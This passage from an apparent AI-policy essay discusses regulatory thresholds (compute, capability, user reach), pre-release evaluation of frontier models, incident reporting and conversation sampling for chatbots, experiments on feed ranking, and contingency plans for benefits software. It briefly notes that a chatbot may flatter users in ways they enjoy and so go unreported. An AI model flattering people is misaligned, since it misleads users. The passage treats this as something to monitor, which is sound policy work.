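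Combined rules can also work in stages. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users to catch the most popular ones. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) favours combining compute with capability tests, and suggests that a developer might get an exemption once a model has fallen out of use. Capability would then determine which models are covered, and low reach could later exempt some of them. Such a rule would have to distinguish abandoned models from unreleased ones, since neither have any public users. The exemption also should not apply to models whose weights are still available to download.

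Arnold and Bernardo also say legislators may worry that an agency will use a law about extreme risks to regulate "mundane online chatbots". Adding reach as a criterion in such a law could increase that worry, so separate laws with separate purposes may be easier to pass.

### Attention that suits each system

Evaluators should test the frontier model before release, and preferably before the laboratory gives it wide access to internal systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to document their safeguards before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats a full safety case, like those used for aircraft and nuclear power, as an aspiration. Evaluators also need to see how the laboratory uses the model, because testing the model alone would not show whether anyone still checks the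 code it writes.

Each new version of the chatbot needs similar tests, and monitoring after release. Some harms appear only after weeks of conversation with a vulnerable person, which a tester can't easily imitate. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system like those for aircraft and medicines. Developers would have to report certain harms, and users could report them voluntarily. The list of harms would be short at first, so that important reports did not get lost among trivial ones. Bommasani and colleagues admit that harms can be underreported even when reporting is compulsory, as some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests. Few users would report flattery they enjoy, so the monitors would also need to review a random sample of conversations.

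Monitoring the feed mostly means running experiments. Reading the code can show that a reply counts for more than a like, but not how this affects people's opinions or happiness. The regulator could require a platform to keep a random group of users on a different ranking for a year and let outside researchers compare them with everyone else. Tests for dangerous abilities would be of little use for the feed.

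The benefits program needs an audit of its decisions and a plan for what to do if the software fails. The office should know who would process claims by hand, how many they could handle in a week, and which claimants would run out of money first. It should also be able to suspend penalties as soon as errors are found, without waiting to replace the software. A regulator could start on this immediately, since none of it requires expertise in frontier AI.
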